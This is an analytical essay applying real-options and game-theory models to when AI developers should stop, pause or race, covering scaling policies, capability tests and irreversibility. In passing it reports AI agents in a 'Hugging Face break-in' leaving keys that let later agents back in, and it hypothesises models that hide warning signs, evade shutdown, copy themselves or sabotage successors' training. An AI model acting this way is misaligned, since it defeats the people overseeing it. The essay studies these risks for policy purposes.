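McGrath and colleagues replied that abandonment is only one kind of flexibility. A company can also expand, shrink, delay or redirect a project, and all of these have option value. They also objected to fixing the criteria at the start, when managers know least. If managers learn during the project that their assumptions were wrong, criteria based on them are probably wrong too.

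Their main example is a company that planned to offer Bluetooth services in public places. The original plan called for a large, irreversible investment on the assumption that millions of people would own Bluetooth devices within three years. After McGrath's advice, the team planned to start with small markets where customers would pay to solve an existing problem. The company later added the project to one of its existing businesses and closed the separate venture, which was easier because it had spent little.

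McGrath and colleagues list other ways to end a failing project. A company can replace the managers, publicly announce a spending limit, invite outside pressure or separate the people who start projects from those who evaluate them. They cite a study of the troubled baggage system at Denver International Airport, where managers recognised the problem, re-examined their plan, looked for alternatives and then exited. Only one part of this process involved comparing the investment with earlier expectations.

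In *Real options and real tradeoffs*, Adner and Levinthal (2004) replied that their critics were treating a strategic choice as an implementation problem. An investment that gives access to a known set of next steps differs from an experiment that keeps revealing new ones. Good management cannot remove the conflict between stopping efficiently and following up what the experiment reveals.

The right way to settle this disagreement depends on how much harm continuing could do. The Bluetooth venture could at worst waste a modest amount of money, so it made sense to let its goals change. If continuing could be ruinous, even rare failures to stop are too many, and a strict rule would be worth having even if it meant losing a few discoveries. Changing direction is also not enough if the danger remains. For example, a developer that stops selling a dangerous model but keeps using it for its own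 research has reduced some risks but not others.

### What companies have done

Adner and Levinthal predicted that companies that really follow options reasoning would abandon projects earlier and more often than others, and asked researchers to collect data on terminations. Most of the evidence is less direct. McGrath and Nerkar, for example, studied drug patents, which provide evidence of when firms enter new areas but little about when they leave.

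Reuer and Leiblein (2000), in *Downside risk implications of multinationality and international joint ventures*, tested whether foreign operations protect companies from poor results, as options theory predicts. *Foreign investments don't reduce risk*, a summary of the study, gives the sample as 332 US manufacturers and defines downside risk as the likelihood of missing a financial target. Multinationals had the same downside risk as companies with only domestic operations, and companies with international joint ventures had higher downside risk.

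A joint venture should be easier to monitor and leave because it is a separate organisation, so this result looks bad for the theory, but it does not prove that the companies failed to stop. In Ohio State University's *International investments don't reduce risk for US firms*, Leiblein points to the cost of managing and coordinating such ventures, and the researchers found that joint ventures between US companies were also associated with higher risk. Belderbos, Tong and Wu (2012) suggest that the protection depends on the mix of countries. A company gains little from being able to move production between two countries if costs in both rise together.

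A later test, *Real Options Logic Revisited*, examined three parts of options reasoning in product development separately. Companies that invested in stages had higher sales of new products. Starting small and moving resources between projects had no effect on sales by themselves. Sales are an incomplete measure because the main benefit of stopping a project is avoiding a loss.

Formal valuation may not help managers much in deciding whether to stop. Adner and Levinthal, explaining why such calculations are difficult, cite a 2001 article in which Bowman and Moskowitz re-examined how well option analysis had worked at the drug company Merck. Managers of an open-ended project cannot say with confidence what the result will be worth, what it will cost, how volatile its value is or how long they have to decide. Even a good valuation is more useful for deciding whether to begin than for deciding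 what to do next.

### The stopping rules of AI developers

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published rules that link safeguards to dangerous abilities in a model. The table summarises Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
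|---|---|---|---|
| What the company looks for | Ability to help make chemical or biological weapons, to sabotage important work, or to automate research | "High" and "Critical" levels of dangerous ability, including cyberattack | "Critical capability levels", including cyberattack and AI research |
| Who decides | The chief executive and a designated officer | Company leaders, on the advice of an internal group | Internal review bodies |
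| What happens next | A published report on whether the benefits justify the risks, with delay required in two situations | At High, no release without sufficient safeguards. At Critical, safeguards during development too | A review of the safety case before release, and before some large-scale internal uses |

These rules mostly specify when a developer must add protection, and seldom when it must stop. Anthropic came closest to a fixed stopping rule in its first policy, published in 2023. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger.

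Anthropic has since loosened the rule in stages. In 2024 it stopped using tests specified in advance, because they could miss new risks or signal danger too early. It also doubled the usual interval between full assessments from three months to six, after finding that the shorter interval led teams to favor frequent tests over good ones. In February 2026 it stopped promising to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level regardless of what other developers did. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the employee who led that rewrite, says that the old policy had given the impression of "binding ourselves to the mast" and that some of its requirements were distorting safety work.

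Anthropic now promises to delay in two situations, both involving a model that can automate AI research. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. In the second, every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that it has contained the catastrophic risks, and Anthropic cannot yet do the same. Elsewhere it "would strongly consider pausing". The reason for this is pressure from competitors, which the next section examines.

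The threshold has been hard to define, and Anthropic has reworded it twice since February. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times their cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automated research is a plausible cause. Since July, a model does not cross the threshold merely because progress would be much slower without it, as long as the overall pace is steady or falling.

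Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was also rewriting its safety framework, most of which dates from 2023, because its models were approaching or reaching the framework's critical thresholds. The Financial Times had reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI says the team remains, according to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026).

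Both sides of the academic debate could claim these revisions as evidence. McGrath and colleagues would expect a developer to know more about dangerous models in 2026 than in 2023 and to update its rules. Adner and Levinthal would point out that criteria are least useful when the people bound by them can rewrite them as soon as they apply. Some of the changes have clear technical reasons, but outsiders cannot easily tell how much convenience also influenced them.

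It would help if someone other than a developer's own leaders decided whether to stop. At Anthropic, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints some of the directors, must approve a risk report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway. In other cases, the chief executive and the responsible officer decide, then inform the board and the Trust. About once a year, an outside firm checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether its decisions were right. The money a developer has already spent on computing adds to the pressure to continue. *Real Options and Resource Reallocation Processes* (Adner, 2007) describes how sunk costs can make it rational for a company to keep investing.

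### What a test can prove

The asymmetry that Adner and Levinthal describe is useful when testing for dangerous abilities, because a test proves that a model has such an ability if the model uses it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test of the company's new model, Astra, on 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. During the test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In other tests, it broke out of a well-protected browser and took control of the computer underneath. These results are enough to conclude, without a theory of AI, that Astra is dangerous in the wrong hands.

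No test can prove that a model lacks an ability, since a better prompt or better tools might bring it out. Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed its threshold for AI research, and that the assessments were "more subjective than we would like".

A developer therefore has to decide how much doubt is enough to stop. Suppose it will gain $1.8 by continuing if all is well and lose L if it is not. It should stop if the chance of trouble is above

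1.8 / (1.8 + L).

If L is $1.2, as in Pindyck's project, it should stop when the chance exceeds 60 percent. The threshold falls to about 4 percent if L is $40 and to below 2 percent if L is $100, so waiting for proof makes sense only when the loss from a mistake is small.

In August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, and on that suspicion it began monitoring all internal use of the model with tools. On 28 August it restarted its largest training run, on future versions of Astra. It confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and released the model two days later, along with its *Safety overview* (2026). Only a small group of testers initially had access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities.

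By then the question had changed from what Astra could do to whether OpenAI's safeguards were good enough, which is much harder to test. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden cyber requests from users trying to get around its restrictions, compared with 59 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also recreated the conditions of the Hugging Face break-in as a trap. Without its usual safeguards, Sol went after the bait in 56 percent of tests, while Astra never did. These results show progress on a known fault, but they are less informative about faults OpenAI has not thought to test for.

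Even after bad news, nobody can show that a model will never be safe enough, because the developer can always propose another safeguard. So a rule that requires sufficient protection can delay a release for weeks without ever ending a project. OpenAI did abandon one model, the research prototype most active in the break-in, but it had never planned to release that model.

### Whether stopping undoes the harm

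Harm may continue even after a developer stops promptly. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model most people then used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas. OpenAI had launched it after automated tests and user trials looked good, although some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. Within days, complaints made the problem obvious, and the company restored the earlier version in about 24 hours.

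The rollback was easy because OpenAI ran the model on computers it controlled and still had the old version. Users could not keep the new one. The rollback stopped the faulty model from giving more advice, but OpenAI could not undo anything people had already done on that advice.

A developer can no longer stop a model's use after bad news if it has published the weights, because anyone can download them and run the model on their own computers. The developer can delete its own copy and publish a better version, but it cannot recall the copies others have downloaded. Weights can also leak. In March 2023, about a week after Meta began sharing its LLaMA model with approved researchers, someone posted the weights online, and copies spread beyond the company's control.

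The difference matters most if the fault takes time to appear. Suppose a model has a state hazard of 0.005 a month because of a flaw that its developer discovers after two months. If the developer runs the model itself and withdraws it at once, the total chance of catastrophe is about 1 percent. If the weights are public, the developer can't withdraw the model, and if people go on using it for five years, the chance is about 26 percent.

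Publishing a model's weights lets many more researchers study it, which may reveal flaws sooner, and a model too weak to do serious harm does not need a recall. But a developer should ask for stronger evidence before it publishes weights than before it offers the same model through its own service, where it can correct a mistake.

The third case is a system that the developer can no longer control. Published weights do nothing until someone runs them, whereas an AI system that had copied itself to other people's computers might resist being shut down. In the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI could still switch the agents off because they ran on its own computers. But shutting down one group did not undo everything it had done, because a later group got back in with keys the first had left behind.

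Anthropic is also concerned about sabotage that nobody notices. A model that does much of a company's research could influence how the company trains its successors, or alter the evidence about whether they are safe. Anthropic's policy generally takes irreversible sabotage to mean unnoticed sabotage. Withdrawing the model would not help if its successors had already inherited the fault.

### Who would be there to stop

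Some people who study the long-term future make a related argument about humanity as a whole. They reason that if we are unsure whether the future will be good, we should make sure humanity survives, because our descendants will know more and can still change course. *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed*, a post on the EA Forum, objects that in the worst futures nobody has both the power and the wish to change course, so the option is worth nothing. It quotes Brauner and Grosse-Holz, who expect most of the harm to come from futures controlled by indifferent or malicious agents, such as misaligned AI.

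The argument concerns whole civilisations, but the same arithmetic applies to a single project. Suppose phase two of Pindyck's project turns out badly half the time, as before. In 49 cases out of 100, the trouble is mild and continuing would lose $1.2. In one case, it is severe and continuing would lose $100. The firm stops in 99 percent of the mild cases but only 10 percent of the severe ones.

A good average record of stopping is not enough if the failures are concentrated where the losses are greatest. This firm stops about 97 percent of the time when it should, yet the project is worth −$0.51. If the same number of failures to stop were spread evenly over mild and severe cases, the project would be worth +$0.36.

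There are reasons to expect this pattern in frontier AI. A model capable enough to do enormous harm is also more likely to be able to hide warning signs or evade shutdown. It is probably also worth more money, so its developer would lose more by stopping. A developer's success in withdrawing flattering or clumsy models is therefore weak evidence that it would manage to withdraw a dangerous one.

The objection has limits. Gloor, also quoted in the post, thinks people have exaggerated the argument from option value but still gives it some weight, partly because our descendants will know more than we do. Stopping also remains useful in ordinary cases. In the example, being able to stop after mild trouble adds about 58 cents to the project's value, while the failure to stop in the severe case subtracts 90 cents. The project would be worthwhile if the firm stopped in at least 61 percent of the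 severe cases, instead of 10 percent.

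## Rivals who may invest first

Staged investment is worthwhile only if the opportunity remains open while the investor learns, and a rival may take it first. Anthropic now makes its promises to delay depend on what its competitors do, because a developer that stops alone may lose its position while others continue.

### How rivals erode the value of waiting

In the main example from McDonald and Siegel's model, a firm should wait until a project is worth twice its cost. Suppose two firms could build the project but the market has room for only one. If one firm plans to invest when the project is worth 2.00 times its cost, the other can take the market by investing at 1.99, so the first would do better to invest at 1.98. The undercutting ends when the project is worth exactly what it costs, because investing any earlier would lose money. At that point the option to invest is worth nothing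 to either firm, though it would be worth 25 cents per dollar of cost to a firm without rivals.

Preemption means investing early to keep a rival from moving first. Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, showed that when two firms can adopt a new technology, the threat of preemption leaves the first adopter no better off than the second. This need not hold with more than two firms. They also found that if being first brings only a small gain, there is an equilibrium in which both firms wait and adopt late, and neither can do better by changing its plan alone. This is the best outcome for them as a pair. Grenadier (2002) combined competition with option pricing and found that rivalry can erode most of the value of waiting, so that firms invest soon after the net present value turns positive.

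Uncertainty can still make rivals hold back. *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition* (Weeds, 1999; published 2002) studies two firms that may start competing research projects with uncertain returns. In one kind of equilibrium, one firm invests before the other, and competition reduces the value of waiting. In the other kind, both firms wait longer than a firm without rivals would, because each fears that starting its own project would set off a patent race. This can happen if the value of the patent is volatile enough and the research is risky enough.

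### A catastrophe that both rivals share

The finance scholar Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that the risk of a catastrophe shared by everyone does not make rivals more cautious, however large the catastrophe. Tan models two players, such as the United States and China, racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI).

Let V be the value of AGI, I the cost of deploying it and π the chance that it is safe. If it is unsafe, each player loses D. The player who deploys first, the leader, takes most of the value, and the follower receives a share S. Their expected payoffs are

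Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

Both players lose D if AGI goes wrong, whoever deployed it, so the term (1 − π)D is in both lines. Subtracting the follower's payoff from the leader's removes it and leaves

(1 − 2S)πV − I.

Leading is better than following whenever this is positive, whatever the size of D. Tan calls this the cancellation effect.

Suppose deployment costs 1, the chance of safety is 0.9, ruin costs each player 100, and the winner takes everything, so S is zero. Tan's three thresholds are then as follows.

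| Threshold | V at which | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Leading is as good as following | I / ((1 − 2S)π) | 1.1 |
| Survival | The leader breaks even, counting its own loss from ruin | (I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π) | 12.2 |
| Social | The two players together break even | (I + 2(1 − π)D) / π | 23.3 |

Tan calls the range of AGI values between 1.1 and 12.2 the "suicide region". If AGI is worth 5, for example, the leader expects to lose 6.5 and the follower 10, so each player would rather lead.

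If the loss from ruin were 1,000 instead of 100, the preemption threshold would still be 1.1, but the survival threshold would rise to 112. The region between the two thresholds widens as the loss grows. In Tan's Proposition 3, the width is given as the preemption threshold minus the survival threshold, which would shrink as the loss grows, but the conclusion that the region widens is correct.

Nuclear deterrence differs because a country that does not strike first can expect to survive, so the possible ruin counts only against striking. With the same numbers, a first strike is worthwhile only if its value exceeds 12.2, and this threshold rises with D.

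Anthropic's rules require extra approval for a risk report that relies heavily on a version of the cancellation argument, which shows that developers take the argument seriously.

The incentive to go first is even stronger for a player who thinks its own AGI would be safer than its rival's. For that player, leading is worth an extra D times the difference between the two chances of safety. In the example, a player who believes its AGI has a 90 percent chance of being safe and its rival's has an 89 percent chance gains an extra 1 from leading, which covers the cost of deployment and lowers its preemption threshold to zero. In this case, a larger D speeds up the race. Tan finds this reasoning in public statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

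Tan therefore doubts that a "warning shot", a limited disaster that shows how dangerous AI can be, would slow the race by itself. A warning shot may convince the players that D is larger than they thought, but D does not affect which of them wants to go first. Tan expects a warning to help only if it leads governments to change the payoffs. The Hugging Face break-in partly fits this account. OpenAI paused some training but restarted its largest run within weeks.

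### Deposits and shared prizes

One of Tan's two proposals for changing the payoffs is for a regulator to require the leader to deposit money before deployment. The leader would lose the deposit if it deployed without an independent safety certificate. The deposit affects only the leader, so it does not cancel out. Because the leader pays in advance, the deposit also avoids the problem of limited liability.

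Tan's formula requires a deposit of 2D, or 200 in the example, to raise the preemption threshold to the social one. Tan concedes that nobody could post a deposit of twice the cost of global ruin, and recommends smaller deposits as a partial deterrent. A deposit of 20 would raise the preemption threshold only from 1.1 to 3.3.

However, the formula does not match Tan's description. Tan writes that an uncertified deployer forfeits the deposit whether or not its AGI proves dangerous, but the formula multiplies the deposit by 1 − π, as if the deployer would lose it only if the AGI were dangerous. If forfeiture is certain, a deposit of 20 is enough to raise the threshold to 23.3. The remedy then costs a tenth of what Tan calculates, provided that the certifier can tell a safe system from an unsafe one.

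Tan's other proposal is to share the prize, for example through a windfall clause, a binding promise to distribute very large profits from AI. In the example, the follower would have to receive about 48 percent of the value to raise the preemption threshold to the social one. A 25 percent share would raise it only to 2.2, and a 40 percent share to 5.6. Prize sharing works in this model only if the winner and loser split the gains almost equally and the loser trusts the winner to pay.

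Tan also considers letting the players monitor each other. A leader who can see that its rival is far behind has no reason to hurry. Having such a lead is one of the two situations in which Anthropic promises to delay. But a player who sees that its rival is about to finish may rush out an unsafe system first. Tan therefore recommends combining monitoring with prize sharing.

### What Tan's thresholds leave out

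Tan assumes that V moves at random, as in McDonald and Siegel's model, but acknowledges that the results do not depend on this assumption. Volatility does not affect the thresholds, and Tan leaves valuing the option to wait to later research. The paper's claim that waiting is worth almost nothing comes from comparing a leader with a follower at a single date.

This comparison leaves out the safety that both players would gain if they both waited. Elsewhere in the model, Tan assumes that the chance of safety grows with research time τ:

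π = 1 − e^(−λτ)

where λ is the speed of learning. Suppose that reaching 90 percent took ten years and that AGI is worth 30, which is above even the social threshold. If the players are equally likely to deploy first, each can expect to gain 3.0 from deployment now. After another year of research the chance of safety would be 92.1 percent and each could expect to gain 5.4, or 5.1 in today's money at 5 percent interest.

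Both players would thus do better to wait at a value where Tan's social planner would already deploy. The social threshold applies the ordinary NPV rule to two players at once. It fails here, as it did in the widget factory, because it shows when deploying is better than never deploying, but not when to deploy.

### Is the AI race a prisoner's dilemma?

Tan's preemption threshold also leaves out the possibility that neither player deploys. The table includes it, with the same numbers and an even chance for each player of being first if both try to deploy.

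| Expected payoff to one player | AGI worth 5 | AGI worth 15 |
|---|---|---|
| It deploys and the rival holds back | −6.5 | 2.5 |
| Both try to deploy | −8.25 | −3.75 |
| It holds back and the rival deploys | −10 | −10 |
| Neither deploys | 0 | 0 |

If AGI is worth 15, the race is a prisoner's dilemma. Each player does better by deploying no matter what the other does, but both would be better off if neither deployed. If AGI is worth 5, each player wants to deploy only if it expects the other to. This is a coordination game with two equilibria, one in which both race and one in which both hold back.

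The survival threshold, 12.2, separates the coordination game from the prisoner's dilemma. Mutual restraint is therefore an equilibrium throughout Tan's suicide region, as long as each player can count on the other. A higher cost of ruin, D, widens the region and can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game. If D were 150 instead of 100, the survival threshold would be 17.8, and players who would have raced for an AGI worth 15 could both hold back. A warning shot that raised their estimate of D might therefore make mutual restraint possible.

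How much a player must trust its rival before holding back also depends on D. If AGI is worth 5, a player should hold back if it thinks there is more than a 21 percent chance that its rival will hold back too. If D is 200, a 10 percent chance is enough.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, reach a similar result for two countries that must each choose a baseline or an accelerated pace. Being first is worth A and being second B. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates has a chance x, below one half, of still being first. If either country accelerates, both pay a cost c. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if

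(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

and a coordination game if c is the larger.

Suppose that being first is worth 100, being second 20, and x is 0.3. Accelerating alone then adds 0.2 × 80, or 16, to a country's expected gains. If the shared cost is 10, both countries accelerate and each expects 50, although each would have expected 60 at the baseline pace. If the shared cost is 30, a country that accelerates alone expects only 46, so neither has a reason to break an agreement to go slowly. Both could still end up racing, because a country that expects its rival to accelerate is better off accelerating too.

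Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again each round until AGI arrives. Cautious development can then last if it earns more in the meantime than racing does, or if each country threatens to accelerate permanently if the other accelerates. That threat works only if the countries can detect cheating. The model assumes that they agree about the size of the risk, which is doubtful for the United States and China.

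Tan replies that Abraham and colleagues describe a choice made before the race begins. Once it is under way, Tan argues, each player should assume that its rival will keep accelerating. The cancellation effect does not prove this assumption. If it is correct, restraint is pointless in both models, but if players can influence what their rivals do, the size of the catastrophe matters again.

Others have also questioned whether racing is the only rational choice. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, call the race to superintelligence a trust dilemma. They start by assuming that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states put survival first, which might lead the United States to race. On those assumptions, they argue, racing also raises the risks of war between great powers, loss of control of the AI and damage to liberal democracy. Root (2026),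 in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that including cumulative risks in a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

### How many rivals there are

Companies face the same problem, and more than two of them are competing. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that each divide their resources between safety and speed, which improves their chance of reaching AGI first. In the model, when the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

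They also find a critical market size above which firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value. Dziuda, quoted by UChicago Harris (2026), explains that a firm that leaves the race would still suffer any catastrophe, so it might as well stay and hope to win. This is close to Tan's cancellation effect, except that here market size determines whether firms end up in that position.

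Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI forward, but its effect on the danger depends on whether the number of competitors is above or below the critical size. With few competitors, extra resources can make AI safer because firms spend part of them on safety. A limit on computing power could therefore make AI more dangerous in a concentrated market. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a firm can sometimes gain by committing to a slower, safer pace, because its competitors then slow down too.

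How much one company can achieve by slowing down alone is uncertain. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) simulates three companies during the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. When the companies race, the period lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If all three follow the rule that is best for them jointly, it lasts 69 months and the chance falls to about 4 percent. If only one follows the rule, its rivals slow down too, but by less than the rule requires, and the industry gets only part of the benefit.

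Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so they are assumptions. The simulation is more useful for separating two causes of the race. Each company ignores the part of the danger that falls on its rivals, and each wants to win the commercial prize. Removing the contest for the prize first closes more than 90 percent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule, or 69 percent if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent. The contest accounts for a smaller share if it is removed second. If every company published its discoveries at once, nobody could get ahead and all would slow to the coordinated pace by themselves, but Gan notes that real open-source releases fall well short of this.

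Falling behind can lead people to take more risks even when they alone bear the danger. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players choose between safe and unsafe actions. A winner who has always acted unsafely has a 60 percent chance of losing everything earned in the game, while the loser faces no such risk. Players who fell behind took more unsafe actions. A risk that only the player bears should deter people more than a catastrophe shared by everyone.

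### Seeing a rival stop

Many of these disagreements come down to whether one developer's decision to stop can change what another does. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that advance a technology at the same speed until each chooses to stop for good. Advancing creates a risk of disaster that would end both firms' profits. The risk disappears once both have stopped, and each firm then keeps earning from what it has built.

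If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, the race always ends at a limited level of technology. Once the hazard of taking one more step exceeds the percentage by which that step would raise a firm's profits, the firm would stop if its rival did. Its rival reasons the same way, so a firm that stops can expect the other to follow.

Suppose that a step would raise a firm's profits by 80 percent when the two are level, and that the hazard starts at 0.2 and grows by a factor of e^0.4, about 1.5, with each unit of progress. The firms then stop after at most

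ln(0.8 / 0.2) / 0.4 = 3.5

units. If the hazard starts at 0.4, they stop after at most 1.7. A greater danger shortens the race, whereas in Tan's model it makes no difference to the preemption threshold. The results differ because a firm that stops in Fudenberg and Koh's model can bring the danger to an end by inducing its rival to stop. In Tan's model the only alternative to leading is to follow a rival who deploys anyway.

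This restraint depends on how quickly each firm learns that its rival has stopped. If detection is too slow, a firm that stops first loses ground while the danger continues. Racing forever can then be an equilibrium, in which disaster is certain. With faster detection the firms always stop eventually, but each prefers to stop second, so they delay past the level at which they would otherwise have stopped. On average the overshoot is at most roughly proportional to the time it takes to detect a stop.

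The outcome also depends on how much the firms trust each other. If each firm thinks it likely enough that its rival is a fanatic who would never stop, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, the firms may stop immediately or race endlessly. Faster detection can make things worse at first, because each firm loses less by waiting for proof that the other has stopped.

Real developers can also pause and start again. Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models firms that can do this while safety research advances at a steady rate. Disaster is possible only when the most advanced AI is ahead of safety research. If the hazard is low, firms race. If it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium and firms keep pace with safety research. In between, either can happen, depending on what firms expect each other to do.

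Both models treat disaster only as a loss of profits. Firms that also cared about harm to other people would find restraint easier. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would join it. Amodei agreed, but said that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Their statements fit a coordination game better than a prisoner's dilemma, in which each would want to continue even if the others paused. Leaders of several developers supported coordinated pacing later that year.

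Secrecy makes such an agreement harder to keep. Fudenberg and Koh find that a longer delay between development and release makes pacing harder to sustain, because a firm that reveals stronger models only at release can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Competitors watching only OpenAI's public products, for example, would not have known the capabilities of the research prototype behind much of the Hugging Face break-in.

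## When delay is also irreversible

Even if every rival agreed to stop, waiting would cause losses, and some of them might be permanent. The case for waiting usually assumes that going ahead cannot be undone, while a developer who holds back this year can still go ahead next year. Environmental economists gave this argument its standard form in 1974, and their successors found conditions under which it does not clearly favor either choice.

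### Developing or preserving a forest

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied decisions such as whether to develop wild land. The owner of a forest can preserve it now and clear it later, but cannot get it back after clearing it. An owner who expects to learn more about the forest's value should therefore lean towards preserving it. Economists call this the irreversibility effect, and it holds even if the owner is not averse to risk. Claude Henry published a similar result in 1974.

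Suppose clearing a forest for farmland would earn $25 million this decade and $80 million in the next. Leaving it standing would earn $10 million this decade. There is a 50% chance that its plants contain useful medicines, and the owner will know whether they do by the next decade. The standing forest would be worth $120 million in that decade if they do and $20 million if they don't. All sums are in today's money.

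| Plan | Expected value, $ million |
|---|---|
| Clear now | 25 + 80 = 105 |
| Preserve for good | 10 + 70 = 80 |
| Decide now to clear next decade | 10 + 80 = 90 |
| Wait, then choose | 10 + 0.5 × 120 + 0.5 × 80 = 110 |

An ordinary cost-benefit study would compare the first two plans and recommend clearing. Waiting is better than either. The quasi-option value is what the coming information is worth to an owner who has not yet cleared the land. If D is next decade's value of the farmland and V that of the forest, it is

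E[max(D, V)] − max(D, E[V])

or 110 − 90 = $20 million here. It is never negative, because an owner who knows more can always do what they would have done without knowing. As in Bernanke's bad news principle, it comes entirely from the chance that clearing would prove a mistake.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, argued that quasi-option value is the same quantity as the real option value in Dixit and Pindyck's work on investment. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, cites a later proof that the two are related but distinct. Quasi-option value measures only the value of learning, while real option value also subtracts the cost of delay. In the example, delay costs $15 million of this decade's income, so the real option value is $5 million.

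If the owner would learn nothing by waiting, waiting would be worth only $90 million, and the owner should clear the forest now. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) stress in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed information arrives with time, whether or not anyone develops the land. If people can learn only by developing the land, they learn nothing by preserving the forest.

Quasi-option value may also be small in practice. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which uncertainty justified preserving more forest but mattered considerably less than ordinary valuation questions, such as how to count the benefits to other countries.

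### When better information justifies less caution

Arrow, Fisher and Henry proved their result for all-or-nothing choices and for benefits that rise linearly. Epstein (1980) considered choices about how much to do, such as how much land to clear. Let x be the amount chosen first, and let J be the best result the owner can then expect, given x and their beliefs. The prospect of better information lowers the best x if the slope of J with respect to x is a concave function of those beliefs, and raises it if the slope is a convex function of them. If the slope is neither, Epstein's condition gives no answer.

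Epstein gives the example of a saver who will later learn the return on their savings. Saving more now keeps more possibilities open. A saver who doesn't mind shifting spending between years should therefore save more if information is coming, but one who strongly prefers steady spending should save less. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, consider such exceptions special and argue that the effect holds more widely than economists had concluded. They also show that the flexible choice is sometimes the larger one. If a firm cannot easily replace machines with workers, buying more machines now gives it a wider range of output later.

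In climate policy, both acting and delaying may be irreversible. *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities* (Kolstad, 1996) describes how a government may want to emit less today because it cannot undo the damage from pollution, but may also want to spend less on pollution control because it cannot recover the money if the danger proves small. In *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, Ulph and Ulph (1997) showed that even the simplest model of global warming fails Epstein's conditions. Using an empirical model, they found that for most parameter values governments should cut emissions less today if better information is coming.

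*Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000) studies a product that may cause harm later, while science gradually reveals how much. The prospect of learning makes it more valuable to keep options open. It also reduces the need for care now, because people will be able to adjust once they know more, which makes the future less risky. According to Narain and colleagues, the first effect outweighs the second in this work if people's prudence, which measures how much more they save when the future becomes riskier, is more than twice their risk aversion.

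For the utility functions economists use most, with curvature γ, risk aversion at consumption c is γ/c and prudence is (γ + 1)/c. Prudence is more than twice risk aversion only if γ is below 1, and economists usually assume it is at least 1. On that assumption, expected scientific progress justifies less caution today. Narain and colleagues reply that the condition is sufficient for the irreversibility effect but not necessary.

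This argument depends on people being able to adjust later, so it is little reason to relax about an AI failure that leaves nobody able to do so. Such a failure resembles clearing the forest, and the question is whether delaying AI resembles preserving it.

### Bostrom's case for launching early

Bostrom argues that delay is much less reversible than it looks, because about 170,000 people die every day and a superintelligence might have saved many of them. His model counts only people already alive and assumes that, without superintelligence, they would live another 40 years on average. If a launch succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once.

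If the only choice is between launching now and never, launching increases life expectancy as long as

(1 − risk) × 1,400 > 40,

so people should accept a risk of up to 97.1 percent. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33.3 percent.

People can also wait while researchers make AI safer. The best length of delay then depends on the risk of launching now and on what share of the remaining risk a year of safety work removes, as these figures from Bostrom show.

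| Risk removed each year | 5% risk now | 20% risk now | 50% risk now | 80% risk now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

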